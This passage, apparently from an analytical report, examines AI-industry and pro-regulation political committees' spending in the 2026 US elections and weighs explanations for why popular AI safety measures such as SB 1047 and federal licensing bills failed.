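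Meta concentrated on state elections, where it could influence the laws that Congress had declined to override. It set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. In February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races, which would be more than either of the two networks spent on the midterms.

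### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. Groups that favour regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million on his behalf.

Bores, whom Leading the Future had campaigned to defeat, lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. He also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

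Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The $19 million spent on his behalf explains his gains at least as well.

The fight also cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman had planned but abandoned after OpenAI employees objected. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One campaign-finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated the public's dislike of AI. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future explained the low share differently, saying that money achieves more in primaries, when voters know less about the candidates.

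### What the win rates show

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two results still to come, and Public First's won 10 of 17. The difference is weak evidence of which policy is more popular, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Backing favourites can greatly raise a group's win rate. Fairshake's candidates, for example, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

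Looking only at competitive races helps, but it creates other problems. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That count combines two industries and includes AI committees that disagree with each other. In Alabama, for example, one of the nine losers had received $960,000 of support from Public First's network in his primary.

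All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when voters were rejecting Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him, and the political scientist Jake Grumbach told *The New Republic* that parties now "rise and fall together in wave elections". Leading the Future spent $4.1 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. She might have lost even without the money, and her defeat doesn't show that voters there wanted AI regulation.

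Most voters wouldn't have learned from the advertisements that AI was at stake. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Fortune reported that the AI and crypto groups' material in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries.

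Candidates who win with a group's support may still disagree with its funders on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

The committees may influence politicians more through fear than by winning races. Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and other politicians noticed. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, but he won anyway, so the threat is probably weaker now.

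### Why popular measures still failed

One explanation is that the industry blocked these proposals. SB 1047 fits this best, since opposition in the state Senate grew during a summer of lobbying even though the bill had become weaker. The shortening of Trump's pre-release review fits it too.

Industry opposition is a more convincing explanation for blocked bills than for everything Congress did about AI. OpenAI and Microsoft both called for licensing in 2023, and Congress did nothing. When some of the industry's allies tried to stop states regulating AI in 2025, they lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. In 2026 the main political committee for stricter rules outspent its main opponent, but Congress passed no law on frontier models. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after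 the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Low priority explains why some proposals stalled without a vote. Romney's licensing bill expired in committee, the Center for AI Policy's draft never found a sponsor, and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill has sat in committee since 2025. No legislator had to oppose them publicly, and few voters would have noticed. Chip tracking also began as a low priority, but it advanced despite the chip industry's objections once smuggling cases and the Nvidia scandal had made it urgent. Low priority can't explain the failure of SB 1047, which received plenty of attention and reached the governor's desk.

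Some legislators also doubted that the measures would work. Nobody could say in 2023 what test a licensed model should pass, and India's ministry withdrew a permission rule that hadn't defined its main terms. But politicians sometimes cite a design flaw when they have other reasons for rejecting a bill, as Newsom's signing of SB 53 after he vetoed SB 1047 suggests.

It is hard to tell whether licensing proposals failed because legislators doubted their design or because industry opposed them, since a duty to publish a safety plan is both easier to draft and cheaper to comply with than a licence. The Chip Security Act offers some evidence that design mattered. Chipmakers disliked it, but legislators could say exactly what it required, and it got further than any federal licensing bill.

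Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, as his party's platform had promised, and none of the three explanations accounts for that. Among the other cases, the low priority voters give the issue explains the largest number of failures, and industry opposition best explains the defeats of measures that came close to becoming law. The two also reinforce each other, because legislators risk little by siding with lobbyists when few voters are paying attention.

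Voters were paying more attention by November 2026, at least to data centres. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. The bill would not require anyone to get permission to train a model.
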